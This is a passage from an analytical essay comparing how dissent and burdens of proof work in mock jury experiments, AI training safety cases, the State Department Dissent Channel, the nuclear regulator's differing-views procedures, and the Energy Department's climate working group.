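| 2 to convict, 2 to acquit | Reasonable doubt | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 to convict, 2 to acquit | Preponderance | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
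| 3 to convict, 1 to acquit | Reasonable doubt | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 to convict, 1 to acquit | Preponderance | 19 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 to convict, 3 to acquit | Reasonable doubt | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to convict, 3 to acquit | Preponderance | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Across both standards, the evenly split juries acquitted in 50% of cases and convicted in 21%. Among those that reached a verdict, five out of six acquitted under reasonable doubt, compared with two out of four under preponderance. The standard-of-proof explanation predicts this pattern, but chance could easily produce it with only ten verdicts (p = 0.30). The juries that began 3 to 1 for conviction do not fit the explanation. In four preponderance juries, the lone juror for acquittal won over the other three, but this happened in none of the reasonable-doubt juries. MacCoun concluded that the results did not support his hypothesis.

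They are weak evidence against it, however, because the instructions barely changed the standard the students applied. When MacCoun asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how sure a juror should be before convicting, their average answer was equivalent to 69% under reasonable doubt and 68% under preponderance. He also calculated a threshold from how good or bad they considered each possible trial outcome. This gave 56% and 52%, the only significant difference among his estimates. If both groups used almost the same standard, their verdicts could not show much about what happens when the standard changes.

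The 1988 experiment was a better test of the explanation because all of its juries began evenly split, while only 14 did in the 1984 study. On balance, the two studies favour the explanation, but the support comes from one laboratory experiment.

In the same table, a lone juror for acquittal persuaded the other three in 15% of cases, and a lone juror for conviction did so in 17%. But the juror for acquittal prevented a verdict in 46% of cases, compared with 17% for the juror for conviction. The numbers of cases are small, but the results suggest that the lone juror for acquittal had an advantage in holding out rather than in persuading the others. In a real court, a jury that cannot agree does not convict, so holding out helps the defendant, at least until a retrial.

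Deliberation also introduced a bias unrelated to the standard of proof. MacCoun had used photographs to vary the defendant's attractiveness. Individual students were no more lenient towards attractive defendants, but after discussion the groups convicted 21% of them and 39% of the unattractive ones.

### Juries in real courts

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, so researchers have looked for the same pattern in real trials. In *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) set out to test the laboratory findings that a jury usually adopts the view of an initial majority of two-thirds or more, and that a jury without one generally acquits or fails to agree.

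Field studies have given less support to the leniency asymmetry than laboratory studies have. In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, Kerr and MacCoun (2012) describe a few that found either no such asymmetry or a "severity asymmetry", in which the faction for conviction does better. The two argue that these studies probably coded their data in a way that understated any leniency asymmetry.

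Results of this kind can depend on how researchers classify each jury's starting votes. Suppose a jury of 12 begins with five votes to convict, five to acquit and two undecided, and then convicts. If a researcher counts the undecided jurors as votes to acquit, the jury seems to have begun with a seven-to-five majority for acquittal. The conviction then looks like a win for the minority, although the jury was evenly split. Enough cases like this could hide a real advantage for acquittal.

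Kerr and MacCoun corrected the data from three field studies for the problem they had identified, and found a leniency asymmetry. This is a substantial but incomplete answer to the claim that real juries show no such asymmetry. It covers only three studies, and Kerr and MacCoun were defending their own earlier finding.

The asymmetry was also weaker than in mock juries. Kerr and MacCoun suggest that the evidence in a typical real trial is more one-sided than in a typical experiment, which would give the standard of proof less influence on the verdict. This is plausible, given how carefully MacCoun had balanced his car theft case, but the re-analysis does not establish it. They also point out that if real juries showed no leniency asymmetry, we would have reason to ask whether jurors were following the reasonable-doubt standard. Real jurors may not be following it, since the students in the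 1984 study hardly did. A cautious estimate is that the standard gives minorities who favour acquittal a modest advantage in real courts, mainly when the evidence is close.

### Safety cases

The jury research is evidence that two minorities with the same right to speak can have unequal influence if one only has to raise a doubt and the other has to remove it. Which one benefits depends on what happens if the doubt remains. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free, even though a guilty defendant may be dangerous. The reasonable-doubt standard is therefore cautious about punishing innocent people, at some risk to the public.

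Some AI developers are moving towards a rule under which doubt would hold a project back. The rule relies on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

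OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

The proposal preserves dissent through a "dissent report", as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Somebody from another team writes the report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert by a set deadline, the run pauses automatically.

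Suppose the ten-person panel were reviewing a training run under these guidelines. If two members warned that nobody had tested the model with internet access, the training team would have to answer them, and one worried leader could stop the run. If two members thought the panel's fears were overstated, they could say so, but a leader who agreed with them could not make the run continue, so the veto fails the swap test.

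If a regulator has to prove that a system is harmful, doubt favours release instead. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The state had to persuade the court, and if it failed, OpenAI could carry on. Under such a rule, companies may gain from manufacturing doubt, as some have been accused of doing in the dispute over climate science.

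Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects to OpenAI's default, which he says is to assume that its training must happen and try to minimise incidents along the way. He thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in guaranteeing this is OpenAI's problem.

### Where the comparison with juries is weak

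The jury experiments compared two well-known standards of proof, whereas safety cases have no settled one. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, but would ideally like a safety case to set an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

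The asymmetry may come from the high standard of proof rather than from the burden of proof. In MacCoun's car theft trial, the judge told all the jurors to presume innocence, and the prosecution had the burden of proof even under the preponderance instruction. If the instructions in the 1988 experiment were similar, the asymmetry disappeared under the preponderance standard even though the prosecution still had to prove its case. Merely requiring a developer to write a safety case might therefore give little advantage to people who warn of danger. They would gain more if reviewers demanded, say, 99% confidence that a run was safe, because an approving reviewer's confidence could then exceed the threshold by at most one percentage point.

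Jurors are also more independent than the people who review safety cases. Courts exclude jurors who have a stake in the result, while OpenAI's reviewers help run the company that wants to train the model, and the employees who raise doubts depend on that company for their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company replied that it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right about the reason, jurors do not have to consider their salaries when they voice a doubt.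 Fear of losing a job could reduce or cancel the advantage that the rule gives to warnings.

Outside reviewers could help. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

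Finally, a jury has to decide what happened in the past using the evidence presented at trial, while the people reviewing a training run are making a forecast and can ask for more evidence. A week of tests with internet access might settle the two panel members' doubt and allow the run to go ahead. A standard of proof favours caution more strongly when no practical test could settle the doubt, as may be true of the most extreme dangers.

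## Government dissent channels: the State Department and the nuclear regulator

An American diplomat who disagrees with the government's foreign policy can send a confidential message to the Secretary of State. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, can formally object to one of the agency's decisions. Neither has a veto, but both are entitled to an answer, and both may argue for more caution or less. The main difference is that foreign policy continues unchanged while the diplomat waits for an answer, whereas an engineer's objection to a draft reactor licence can delay the licence.

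### How the Dissent Channel works

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that more than 50 diplomats signed a letter in November 1970 opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Somebody leaked the letter, and President Richard Nixon telephoned a senior official to demand that the department fire everyone who had signed it. The department kept them on, and three months later it gave its officers the right to submit dissenting statements. The chair of a forum for younger officers then complained that nobody had to act on these statements. In April 1972, the department created the channel and made one office responsible for replying.

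Although the channel grew out of opposition to a war, one of the first dissents called for more intervention. In 1971, staff at the American consulate in Dhaka appealed to the Nixon administration to stop the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The appeal did not change American policy.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, limited the channel to American citizens employed by the department or by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), excluding contractors, retired staff and foreign employees. Messages had to concern foreign policy, and complaints about fraud or management went elsewhere. The Policy Planning Staff, a group that advises the Secretary, had to send copies to the Secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledge the message within two working days and normally reply in full within 30 to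 60 working days. The rules did not suspend the disputed policy while a reply was pending.

They did forbid reprisals. A manager who punished a dissenter, or revealed their name to unauthorised people, could be disciplined, and supervisors could not count a dissent against its writer in a performance review. This protection has sometimes failed. According to a student law brief from GW Law, the department fired Tom Boyatt five days after he sent a dissent about Cyprus in 1974, and took five months to acknowledge the message. In 1994, four diplomats in Dublin objected to a visa for the Irish republican leader Gerry Adams. The department's inspector general later found that the ambassador had retaliated against two of them.

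The rules pass the swap test, because a diplomat may argue either that a policy is too weak or that it is too strong. Berndt and Holzer describe dissents of both kinds among the 404 messages in the department's retired files, but do not count each kind.

Berndt and Holzer believe that messages sent through the State Department's dissent channel have influenced policy, often by changing how officials thought about a problem years later. The Foreign Service Journal (2017), however, judged that only a handful had affected policy. Berndt is a historian at the department and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it better than most people but also have reasons to think well of it. The recent dissents they credit with new policies are still classified, so outsiders cannot check their claim. If few dissents change a decision, the channel can do little to make foreign policy more or less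 cautious.

### Bosnia, Syria and Kabul

In 1992, several diplomats used the channel to protest that the United States was failing to act against genocide in Bosnia. The legal scholar Neal Katyal credits their cable with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995. This is difficult to establish, because in those three years Bosnian Serb forces massacred about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica and NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions. Either event could explain more of the change in American policy than the cable.

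In June 2016, about 50 officials, most of them mid-level and working on Syria, called for air strikes on Syrian government forces, hoping to push President Bashar al-Assad into accepting a ceasefire and negotiating. *In Internal Document, U.S. Diplomats Demand Syria Action* (Snyder, 2016) reports that the war had by then killed perhaps half a million people. President Barack Obama had authorised strikes in Syria only against Islamic State and other groups the United States considers terrorists. He feared another long war like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and his military commanders were also reluctant.

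The signatories disagreed more with President Obama than with John Kerry, the Secretary of State they were writing to. Kerry had made similar arguments inside the administration and called the cable an important statement. Many members of Congress also wanted more military action. Obama still left office without ordering the strikes. His successor, Donald Trump, fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, but he said he was responding to a chemical attack a few days earlier.

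In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse as American troops withdrew. The withdrawal continued, and the government fell in mid-August, about 23 working days later. Under the 1998 rules, a full reply to the cable would not normally have been due for at least another week. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, told the Senate that year that he had taken the dissents he read into account in his thinking and actions. But he at first refused to show Congress the Kabul cable, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, and offered a briefing instead. Outsiders therefore found it hard to judge whether the cable had changed anything.

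None of the three cables clearly changed the policy it criticised. The Kabul diplomats were right about the danger, but that gave them no power to slow the withdrawal.

### When inaction also kills

The cautious side is easy to identify when one policy is dangerous and the alternative is to leave things alone. In early 2003, Ann Wright, a diplomat in Mongolia, used the State Department's dissent channel to oppose the coming invasion of Iraq. Hers was the cautious side because the United States could avoid the war she warned against by not invading.

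The Syria cable is harder to classify because its signatories were a minority who both warned and reassured. They warned that the killing would continue if the United States did nothing, but they considered air strikes less dangerous than Obama did.

Suppose officials had expected that, without strikes, another 20,000 people would die over the next year. With strikes, they saw a 90% chance that the fighting would subside after 12,000 deaths and a 10% chance of a wider war with 60,000 deaths. Strikes would then lead to an average of 0.9 × 12,000 + 0.1 × 60,000 = 16,800 deaths. An official who wanted the fewest deaths on average would order the strikes, while one who most wanted to avoid the worst outcome would not, and both could reasonably call their choice cautious.

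The Kabul cable raises a different difficulty, because people who agreed about the danger could still disagree about what to do. An official who took the warning seriously might have kept troops in Afghanistan longer, exposing them to attack. Another might have evacuated people sooner, at the risk of frightening the Afghan army into giving up.

These difficulties do not affect the swap test, but they make it hard to tell whether the channel is neutral in effect, because someone would have to classify each message as cautious or not. Two people who read all 404 messages could reach very different totals. Their totals would be more reliable if they first specified the harms, such as deaths of American troops or of foreign civilians, and counted cautious messages separately for each.

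The ten-person panel would face the same problem if the hospital network planned to use the new AI model to catch diagnoses that doctors miss. Patients could then die because of a delay, so both pairs of objectors would be warning about deaths.

### The channel in 2025 and 2026

The Dissent Channel appears to have survived the upheaval at the State Department after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The State Department (2025) still tells staff in its manual that if they cannot agree with a report, they may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". It also exempts dissents sent through the channel from the review it requires for employees' public statements (State Department, 2026).

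The surrounding rules have changed more. The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) reports that the American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, had found 43 substantive changes to the manual's rules on personnel, and many more elsewhere. None of the few it singles out for members concerns the Dissent Channel, but one removed the principle that similar offences should receive similar penalties. This could weaken the protection against reprisal, because a dissenter punished for a minor offence could no longer use that principle to object that colleagues had received lighter penalties.

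Diplomats continued to use the channel. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* describes a message urging Secretary of State Marco Rubio to stop dismantling USAID. The signatories wrote that the freeze on life-saving aid had already caused irreparable harm to millions of people, but the government still dismantled the agency. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), another dissent cable from USAID staff won the association's 2025 Rivkin Award, although Rubio had publicly denied that the cable existed.

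Fear may have stopped other people from writing. An opinion article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) argued that the administration was deliberately making employees afraid to disagree, and said that the previous Secretary had read every dissent. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports a survey from August and September 2026 that received 1,061 responses. Some respondents said that reports from abroad had to fit Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The survey is better evidence that such pressure exists than of how common it is, because the association is in open conflict with the administration and its most dissatisfied members may have been the most likely to reply.

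Use of the channel has risen and fallen with the political climate before. Diplomats sent a record 33 messages in 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged dissent, but only five in 1982, when many believed that the Reagan administration did not welcome dissent. Fearful staff withhold whatever their current leaders least want to hear. That will mostly be warnings about acting when leaders are eager to act, but it may be calls to intervene when leaders are as reluctant as Obama was in Syria.

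The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) has proposed ways to make dissent safer. Its *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* recommends that agencies accept anonymous dissents, let staff appeal when managers reject their dissents, and publish information on how often staff use the channels and how often they report retaliation. POGO based many of these recommendations on the practices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

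### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The commission makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, and its staff settle most disagreements informally. If that fails, they have two formal procedures. Someone who helped write or review a draft can file a *non-concurrence* before the agency issues it, explaining why they disagree. Anyone on the staff who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel examines the objection, a senior manager decides, and the person who filed it can appeal to the executive director for operations.

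An internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), considered how to improve both procedures. It collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions from sources including the agency's staff, power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry. Contributors broadly agreed that the agency should not restrict who could use the procedures, but should match the effort it spent on each dissent to the importance of the issue. They also thought the procedures worth keeping even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to express their views and get a response.

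Harrison compared the commission with other organisations, including the air traffic branch of the Federal Aviation Administration, which accepted non-concurrences only for "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantive flaws in the process. A nuclear regulator that accepted only serious safety concerns would shut out an engineer who thought a safety rule pointless. The commission did not restrict entry, so staff could use its procedures either to raise safety concerns or to argue that a safety rule was unnecessary.

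Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use the procedures about ten times a year or fewer, but it does not report how many dissents called a decision too lenient and how many called it too strict. A count based on public files would also miss some cases. For example, an NRC staff paper on reactor inspections mentions a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings, but the agency has not published the part that contains the objection.

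### The broken generator at Palo Verde

A well-documented case of dissent against leniency comes from the Palo Verde power station in Arizona. In December 2016, one of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor there exploded during a test. These generators power the safety equipment if the normal electricity supply fails. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of action. The owner asked for 21 days and later for 62, and the regulator approved both requests.

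Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region, filed differing professional opinions against both approvals. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes the panel's review. One of the four panel members came from a list of candidates that Pruett had suggested. The panel made 18 observations, many of which supported him. The regulator's own guidance told staff not to consider requests to run for longer than 14 days with a generator missing. The owner's risk calculation had also assumed that all the other emergency equipment would work perfectly while the generator was broken. A majority of the panel still concluded that the regulator had been right to approve the requests.

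Lochbaum, who monitored the industry for the Union of Concerned Scientists, could not understand how the panel had found so many reasons to agree with Pruett and then rejected his conclusion. The panel's findings may still be consistent, since staff can document a decision badly and still make the right one. But Lochbaum's account shows that a dissenter may gain little even when a panel confirms most of his criticisms. The panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had ended, too late for Pruett's objection to shut down the reactor while the generator was broken.

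The panel also noticed that in 2015 the regulator had refused a request from the D.C. Cook power station in Michigan to run a reactor for up to 65 days with one generator missing. The panel found no discernible difference between the two requests. An engineer who thought the Cook refusal too strict could have used the same procedure as Pruett to argue for less caution, pointing to the same kind of inconsistency.

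She might not have needed to, because the owner of a power station has engineers and lawyers who can make that argument. Members of the public who might be harmed by a lenient decision are much less likely to know about it in time, although groups like Lochbaum's do some of this monitoring for them. This is a reason to expect more internal dissents against leniency than against strictness, but only a count of the case files could confirm it.

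### The 2026 reform

In March 2026, the commission announced that it would handle dissents much faster. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions is now 11 to 21 business days, down from 135, which the agency did not always meet.

Staff now use a screening tool to rank each dissent by safety significance, and the agency spends more effort on those that rank higher. Staff also check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers now set aside their normal duties until they finish reviewing a dissent. In two trials with non-concurrences, the process took an average of 7.5 business days.

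The reform has political as well as practical origins. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the commission to ensure that a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules was "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". Trump ordered reforms in 2025 to make the agency more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had also called for faster decisions and for settling disputes without escalating them. But Harrison's review had recorded wide agreement on matching effort to importance seven years before Trump's order, so the idea did not come only from people who wanted quicker licences. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past dissents had little to do with safety and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

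The evidence for that last claim is thin, since it comes from the agency and the two trials did not include a differing professional opinion. A panel with 21 days might not have found all 18 of the problems at Palo Verde. The screening tool also requires someone to judge how serious an issue is before anyone has fully investigated it. Pruett and the staff who approved the owner's requests disagreed about how serious the issue was. A screener who shares the majority's view could rank a warning low because the majority already thinks it is mistaken.

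The ranking may put dissents that argue for less strictness at a greater disadvantage. An engineer who objects to a pointless inspection is claiming that dropping it would hardly affect safety. If she is right, her dissent will rank low unless the tool also counts wasted money and lost electricity. An equally sound dissent from a colleague who thinks the inspection is too lax could rank high. The commission accepts both dissents for review, but it would probably spend more time on the colleague's.

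The shorter deadlines, by contrast, may make it easier to object to strictness. Suppose both engineers object to a draft licence for a new reactor, which cannot start until the agency issues the licence. Under the old procedure, either objection might have delayed the reactor by 12 weeks. That would have suited the engineer who thought the licence too lax, but the one who thought it too strict wanted to help the reactor, so she might well have kept quiet. If the agency meets its new targets, her objection will delay the reactor by two or three weeks, and she has less reason to stay silent. But the reform may also give such objections less attention.

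### Speaking, delaying and blocking

As with the panel's right of delay, whom the wait helps depends on the starting point:

| Power | Example | While the dissent is pending | Whom the wait helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Cable to the Secretary of State | The policy continues | Supporters of the current policy |
| Speaking | Pruett's objections to the Palo Verde approvals | The reactor may keep running | People who think the reactor safe enough |
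| Delaying | Non-concurrence on a draft licence for a new reactor | The reactor stays shut | People who fear the reactor |
| Delaying | Non-concurrence on a draft safety rule for working reactors | The reactors run without the new rule | People who think the rule unnecessary |
| Blocking | One leader's veto over an AI training run | The training stops, and nobody can overrule the leader | People who fear the training |

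A dissent that delays a licence therefore favours caution, whatever the dissenter argues, while one that delays a new safety rule works against caution. At a regulator that spends most of its time on licences, dissent will more often have the first effect.

Delay can change a decision as well as postpone it. A company that loses money each day a dispute continues may accept stricter conditions to end it, even if the dissenter's argument is weak. A faster procedure reduces this pressure, but it also gives a dissenter with a strong argument less time to gather evidence or win over colleagues.

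### Acting alone and vetoing alone

A dissenter who can act without permission has more power than one who can only delay. Suppose five laboratories each have a copy of the same dangerous AI model, and any of them can publish it for anyone to download. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 41%. If publication required all five to agree, the chance that they would all misjudge the model and publish it would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

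Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want to serve the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects the others. They show that if each person relies only on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. They propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations.

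The chance of a leak also rises with the number of signatories. If 50 people sign a confidential cable and each has an independent 2% chance of passing it to a journalist, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had both quoted the Syria cable by June 2016, although someone other than a signatory may have leaked it.

The principle of conformity allows people to voice disagreement. A laboratory that disagrees with the other four can still argue that the model is safe. The principle also sometimes restrains the most worried party rather than the least worried. If five countries could each bomb Syrian government forces, the one most alarmed by the killing would probably act first, and the principle would hold it back.

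Requiring everyone to agree has its own cost, which is wrongful blocking. Suppose the model is actually safe and each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any of them can veto publication, the chance that they block a safe model is 41%. A majority vote makes both mistakes uncommon:

| Rule for five laboratories | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
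|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree to release | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| All five must agree to release | 0.001% | 41% |

Whether giving every laboratory a veto is better than a majority vote depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of the models under review are dangerous, the veto is better only if a wrongful release does at least 47 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If one model in ten is dangerous, the ratio has to be more than 420. A catastrophe could easily be that much worse than a late product. For an ordinary fault that the company can repair after release, a majority vote would do better.

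Some decision rules give each of several parties a veto. Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safety cases, at least three senior leaders could each stop a training run. If three leaders each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe run, they would stop about 27% of safe runs. In the United Nations Security Council, each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution to authorise force. A veto can prevent a reckless war, but it can also block an intervention that would have stopped a massacre, the kind of failure the Bosnia dissenters were protesting.

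These figures all assume that people make mistakes independently, but five laboratories that relied on the same flawed test would tend to be wrong together. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of releasing a dangerous model would be 10% under all three rules, and the veto would add no protection. People who had noticed the flaw, such as the two panel members who knew that the testers had switched off the model's internet access, could help by telling the others before they voted.

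## Climate science: who claims protection for dissent

In March 2025, the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, assembled five researchers to review climate science, including evidence against the mainstream view. He said the country needed open and respectful debate. Most climate scientists reject the five researchers' views, but a cabinet member backed them. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* reports that, at about the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next national climate assessment. Either group could have claimed that its views needed protection.

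### Two minorities

The usual reference point is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2021, it concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 2.5°C to 4.0°C in the long run. James Hansen, who warned Congress about global warming in 1988, and his colleagues are in a warning minority because they estimated 4.8°C in *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023). Wright's five researchers, a reassuring minority, argued that climate models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide and that methods based on observations give lower figures.

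In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" when they make official estimates. Science traditionally treats a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed danger, which makes researchers reluctant to publish alarming figures. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) cite studies which found that the IPCC had underestimated both sea level rise and carbon dioxide emissions. The underestimate of emissions may not have lasted, since Dessler and Kopp, in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, place current emissions near the middle of the range the IPCC used in 2021.

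Brysse and colleagues also suggest that some scientists understate their results because they have seen peers attacked as alarmists. One scientist told the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that she felt more "secure" when she kept her estimates conservative. A few remarks like this cannot show how common the fear is. But if the fear does lower estimates, amplifying the reassuring minority could make the warning minority quieter, even under a rule that lets both speak.

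### The Climate Working Group

Wright's group called itself the Climate Working Group. Its members were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who study satellite temperature records; Judith Curry, a retired Georgia Tech professor; Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution; and Ross McKitrick, an economist. They agreed to take part on condition that nobody in government would edit their conclusions, and they had about two months to write a draft. The Energy Department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, in July 2025. Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had concentrated on topics that recent assessments played down or left out.

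The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate. But they argued that models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that the economic damage might be smaller than commonly believed. They thought overly aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that American policies would have a direct effect on the global climate too small to detect.

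Climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp brought together more than 85 experts, who wrote over 400 pages of criticism in the 30 days allowed for comments. They accused the group of choosing data selectively. For example, the group had highlighted the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet, to argue that models overestimate warming. It had also written, without a supporting statistical analysis, that American tide gauges showed no obvious acceleration in sea level rise. The global rate of rise more than doubled between 1992 and 2024, from about 0.08 to 0.18 inches a year, and Dessler and Kopp report an acceleration in the American gauges too.

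Nearly 11% of the group's citations were to their own work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science. This is weaker evidence of bias, because people who hold a rare view have fewer colleagues to cite.

Some of the complaints came from scientists the group had cited. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*) that the group had correctly reported her finding that some crops grow faster with extra carbon dioxide but ignored her finding that wheat and rice become less nutritious. Benjamin Santer, one of the first scientists to detect human influence on the climate, objected that the group had cited his research to support the opposite of what it found. He and three colleagues published a rebuttal in a scientific journal, according to SciTechDaily's *Leading Climate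 Scientist Rebuts “Factually Incorrect” US Government Climate Claims* (2026).

Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the 400 pages looked like exactly the discussion he had hoped for, though he had not yet read them in detail. DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as ‘Junk Science’* reports that Curry called them a "laudable effort" but, after skimming them, saw no reason to change any conclusion. In her blog post *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) complained that policy on atmospheric science had become a matter of activism and "consensus enforcement".

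### The lawsuit and the repeal

In August 2025, two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how Wright had formed the Working Group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the government to open their meetings and records to the public and have a fair balance of views. The Working Group had met at least 18 times in secret. The government first argued that the law did not apply. By December, it had stopped contesting the claim that it broke transparency laws, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

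The Act passes the swap test. If another secretary secretly recruited five scientists who all thought the IPCC was too optimistic, the committee would break the same rules. The Act also lets minorities advise the government, provided they do so in public and alongside people who disagree.

Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used the group's report to argue that the science was too uncertain to support the "endangerment finding", the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal limits on these gases rest on that finding, which the EPA proposed to repeal in August 2025.

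By the time the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it had stopped relying on the report, citing in a footnote "concerns raised by some commenters". The agency argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate emissions in response to global climate change. *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, suggests that the agency probably feared its scientific claims would not stand up in court. The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), still included one claim close to the group's, that limits on vehicle emissions do not materially affect the dangers the agency identified in 2009.

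The group's dissent therefore helped start the repeal but did not become its official basis. The scientists who responded to it may have forced the agency to change its argument, but the agency still went ahead with the repeal.

By late 2026, the group had disbanded and the repeal remained in force. States, cities and campaign groups were challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In October, the court refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while their case continued (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). In November, Dessler wrote in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026) that one of the five had told him they had a revised version. He argued that scientists would consider it a sham unless the group answered its critics as peer review requires.

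### Manufactured doubt

Dessler and Kopp compare the group's methods to those of the tobacco industry, which paid for studies that questioned whether smoking causes lung cancer. Oreskes and Conway made this history famous in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). People manufacture doubt when they promote objections to a scientific finding to delay action on it, whether or not the objections are sound. If a regulator has to prove harm before it can act, the product stays on sale while the argument continues, even if the objections never win.

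Biddle and Leuschner give the example of the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that showed a sharp rise in temperatures in the twentieth century after centuries of little change. In 2003, Stephen McIntyre and McKitrick, who later joined the Working Group, published a paper claiming that the graph rested on bad data. But McIntyre and McKitrick had used an incorrect version of the data. A senator still used their paper to oppose a climate bill that year.

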